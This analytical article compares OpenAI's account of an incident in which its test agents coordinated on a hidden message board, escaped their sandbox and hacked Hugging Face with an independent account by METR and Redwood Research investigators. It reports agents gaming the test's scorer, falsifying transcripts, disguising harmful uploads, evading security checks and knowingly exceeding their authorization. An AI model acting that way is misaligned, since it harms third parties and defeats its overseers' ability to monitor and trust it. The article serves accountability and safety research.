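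OpenAI declined to let the model make many attempts at every test and keep the best one, because it expected little gain from rerunning everything. How much extra attempts help depends on the test. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, and it can usually detect when it has broken in. On a biology question, it may be unable to identify which of its ten answers is right, so extra attempts help less. OpenAI had tried the technique on its hacking tests, where it matters most, so its decision not to use it on all the others seems defensible.

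METR raised a similar point about Claude Opus 4 two months later. Anthropic had described the model as error-prone on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but METR thought that an expensive setup, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, might make it reliable at some hour-long software tasks. METR considered this a minor issue because such a setup would be impractical and the model would still be far from capable of serious sabotage.

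OpenAI also declined to drop ProtocolQA, a biology test in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite the objection that it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but said it gave a safety signal that no other test did. Both points can be true, and whether the test is worth keeping depends on how OpenAI uses the score. Because the test is imperfect, a low score is weak evidence of safety, but a high score may still be a useful warning.

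The reviewers changed OpenAI's method and its paper, but not its conclusion. OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, but that total is a poor measure of how well it listened, because a clearer sentence counts the same as a new experiment and OpenAI decided what counted as acting on a recommendation. The three urgent recommendations it didn't adopt deserve more attention. In October 2025, METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare the two accounts.

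Outsiders can also test OpenAI's conclusion, which they couldn't do with a model kept private. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can download gpt-oss and try to make it more dangerous than OpenAI did. One success would refute the conclusion, while a failure would support it only to the extent that the attempt was serious. Publishing a successful method would be dangerous, so a government institute that could report the result without the method would be better placed to try than an academic group.

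## How did the independent account of the Hugging Face incident differ from OpenAI's?

Outsiders can't test the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident the way they can test gpt-oss, because OpenAI has restricted access to it. Public information about the incident comes mainly from OpenAI, Hugging Face, and three investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices.

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block such work, as is common in tests of ability. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but some of them found ways to leave one another messages inside OpenAI's systems and to get onto the internet. From July 11 to 13, 2026, they broke into Hugging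 Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### OpenAI's changing account

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account the next day. It said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It didn't mention that agents had worked together. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

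OpenAI described the agents' improvised message board at a security conference on August 5. On August 26 it published a 38-page technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The independent report by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came out the same day.

OpenAI's July account made the company look more alert than it was. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was accurate but incomplete. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. In the technical report, OpenAI added that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. On June 27, on-call staff traced an earlier alert to the agents and advised that the test could continue.

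These admissions are credible because they could hurt OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI is candid in general, because the facts might have come out anyway. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### The two August accounts compared

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Kind of difference |
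|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part | No count | About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack | Emphasis |
| What they were after | Solutions to the test; the blog post adds a way past the grader | Mainly information about how the test was scored | A contradiction about the main motive, which the blog post narrows |
| Whether they knew it was out of bounds | Barely discussed in the technical report; the blog post quotes agents' doubts | They often wrote that it was, and nearly always went on | Emphasis |
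| Whether they falsified records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | An apparent contradiction |
| Whether they hid from people | Little evidence | Rare and weak signs, with a warning that the search may have missed stronger ones | Confidence |
| What happened before and after, and why | May to July, including the agents' training | Mostly outside the agreed terms | Scope |

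OpenAI counted the damage, including 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran their own commands and four private code repositories that they downloaded, but not the agents involved. The investigators counted 700 agents, using a broad rule under which an agent that only searched for exposed Hugging Face passwords or keys could count as a participant. A stricter rule would give a smaller number. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack joined in, so it clearly wasn't the work of a few unusual agents.

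One sentence in OpenAI's technical report attributed the main chain of break-ins to "an instance" of its research model, which could suggest that a single agent was responsible. Wijk and colleagues traced the first access to Hugging Face's private data to one agent and the first commands run on its servers to another. OpenAI's detailed narrative also describes several agents, so "an instance" looks like loose wording.

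The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report, like its July account, describes agents trying to find or steal solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

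The investigators used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a reason for 97 of them, and getting solutions or records of earlier attempts was a reason for 89. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two reasons were often hard to separate.

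The agents' behavior once they could produce the flag is better evidence. If they had mainly wanted answers, they should have lost interest in Hugging Face, but they went on to attack it. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that most agents already had the correct flag and that their beliefs about the grader kept many of them going. Its July claim that the agents were searching for solutions was therefore too narrow. OpenAI has largely accepted this correction, although the technical report it published the same day as the blog post still gives the older explanation.

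The correction makes the incident look worse, because an agent that studies the examiner in order to deceive it goes beyond stealing an answer and attacks the means of detecting cheating. The deception was also pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have passed just by submitting it.

Wijk and colleagues found many agents writing that Hugging Face was outside their task, or asking whether the attack was ethical. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered that manipulative. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

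The investigators based their finding that agents understood they were out of bounds on a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. Even in a sample of 30, up to about 10% of agents could have thought so without one turning up. OpenAI's blog post supports the investigators' finding. It quotes an agent calling the attack "arguably unauthorized" and describes another that paused over the harm until a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

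**Concealment.** The two accounts disagree most sharply about the agents' records. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Yet the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators contain false entries, in which an agent appears to run one command but the recorded output comes from something else.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system wrote it, and the investigators found no successful change of that kind either. Or its graders and monitors may read different records from the ones it shared. OpenAI received a draft containing the investigators' finding a week before it published, so it probably meant something narrower by its wording. If it meant neither, its statement is wrong. OpenAI could settle the matter by naming the records its monitors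 read and running the monitors on the 96 transcripts.

The two sides agree that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators also found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. Some agents put harmless-sounding labels on harmful uploads to Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary leaves out the security checks and contrasts human reviewers only with "automated task graders".

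A smaller discrepancy is the number of working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on the morning of July 10. Wijk and colleagues describe two, while OpenAI counts 14. The two may have been only the first ones found. Hugging Face could check this in its records, and neither account depends on the answer.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken through the intended flaw, while OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These figures are probably compatible, because OpenAI's grader didn't check the method, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by another route. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped drive the agents to cheat,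 as both sides agree.

### How the inquiry worked

On July 29 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the influence of the test. The first six resemble questions in a general proposal for such inquiries that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The request was reasonable, but that question was also the most likely to shift some blame from OpenAI to the test.

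OpenAI set the period to run from June 26, when agents first gained administrator access to the service that later carried their messages, to July 13, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But almost all the evidence came from July 7 or later, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then.

The independent investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either, so nobody could test an explanation by changing the instructions, as researchers had done in the shutdown dispute.

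OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than 100, so readers often have to rely on a paraphrase. According to the redaction statement, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. A redaction statement doesn't cover such changes. A list of the important ones would have let readers judge whether OpenAI had corrected mistakes or softened findings.

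OpenAI read the investigators' drafts and used their work in its own report, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't respond to its sentence about the logs. Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because OpenAI's report partly draws on the investigators' work and both rely on records kept by OpenAI.

### What more transcripts changed

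| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | How agents used the message board and reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Who led the large projects, the order of events, and that agents had falsified some records |

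OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much relevant activity was missing from those transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and estimated that the 285 transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

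The investigators had asked for broader data on August 3. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. In their August 7 draft, the investigators warned that they might have missed important events. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set of data. The warning probably helped prompt the invitation, since if the warning had been published, readers would have asked what was in the other transcripts.

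The new transcripts came from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. The check is worth copying in other audits because it lets an evaluator measure how complete a developer's data is. However, it can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because that agent would be missing from both the messages and the new transcripts.

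The investigators made some of the report's most important findings on their third visit. They had repeatedly seen the name "PHASEONE" on the board and assumed it was a project stage. It turned out to refer to an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered the falsified records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. "Our view of the incident changed in big ways," Cotra said in an article carried by The Indian Express. Had they published after the second visit, they would have been honest about the report's gaps but missed the agents' main organiser and the tampering.

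### An investigation that relied on a participant

The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the transcript analysis so that they could finish in time, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but they often had to rely on analysis they hadn't verified.

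Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made it sound too bad. The AI analysis also contained ordinary errors, such as a chart that overlooked a large amount of data.

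If a tool tends to excuse the agents, the misconduct it does report is fairly convincing, especially where a person has read the passage, but its failure to find misconduct is less convincing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the agents made serious attempts to deceive people. If a careful analyst would miss such attempts 10% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 4%. If a sympathetic analyst would miss them half the time, finding none lowers it only to about 18%. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore deserves more doubt than the conclusion that they knowingly broke the rules.

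Wijk and colleagues warned that the tool may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so claims about how well they worked together need some caution.

The analysis agents could also have deliberately deceived the investigators. The investigators noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed one. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from today's models but thought that would probably change.

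A later inquiry could reduce the problem without waiting for more trustworthy models. It could have another developer's model read the same transcripts, choosing one with downloadable weights so that nothing has to leave the company's premises. It could also plant transcripts with known deception among the real ones and count how many the tool reports. Neither step would take much of the investigators' time, which they lacked most.

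The investigators found falsified records in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because their search missed at least one agent known to have falsified records. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. A skilful forgery might leave no trace, but the investigators reasoned that agents would have produced some intermediate cases first, and they saw none. The tampering mostly weakens the assurance that nothing worse was hidden. The main account of the attack doesn't depend on the 96 transcripts, because some 1,200 others would remain even if all 96 were worthless.

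Agents may also have altered the message board's records before OpenAI copied them on July 20, because they had already gained administrator control of the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered much, since they saw no successful deletion and little reason for agents to delete anything, but they couldn't rule it out.

### What the inquiry left out

The agreement left out three topics that were in METR's general proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might fix it. It also left out the agents' attack on OpenAI itself. On July 19 the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and they read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

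Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the New York Times, in an article that The Indian Express republished, that the inquiry had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood might gain from wider access in future, but his criticism is more persuasive because his own chief scientist took part in the inquiry.

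Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, rejected the argument that protecting trade secrets justifies narrow access. She said outside experts can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. The comparison is partly fair, but aircraft investigators have legal powers, whereas OpenAI could have declined to let anyone in.

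OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report, that the collaboration set an important precedent, and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. This doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection to the scope. The investigators were also grateful, telling Forlini that OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent" (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). They acknowledged that their fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI gave them far more than it first offered, and without the investigators the public might not know about the 700 agents or the falsified transcripts.

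On the excluded topics, readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. Some of what OpenAI volunteered is unflattering, such as its finding that training had rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment. Its reassurances need more checking than these admissions. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had also used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors for its own review. If the current system includes those improvements, it was likely to catch this incident, and only a new kind of misbehaviour can show how well it works. METR and Redwood also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in October, which is another reason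 for caution.

On July 28, OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose these incidents. OpenAI's statement may still be true, because these incidents could be less serious. But an inquiry free to look for similar incidents might have found them before Reuters did.

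### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR for its own incidents, in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial agreement that lasts eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and that both sides can agree to extend. Anthropic said that METR would have broad access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and that employees could share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for a wider pattern, which it couldn't do at OpenAI.

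Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9. If the eight weeks began then, they ended on November 4 unless the two sides extended them. METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents as of November 23. That is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one, because the list also omits its report on Hugging Face.
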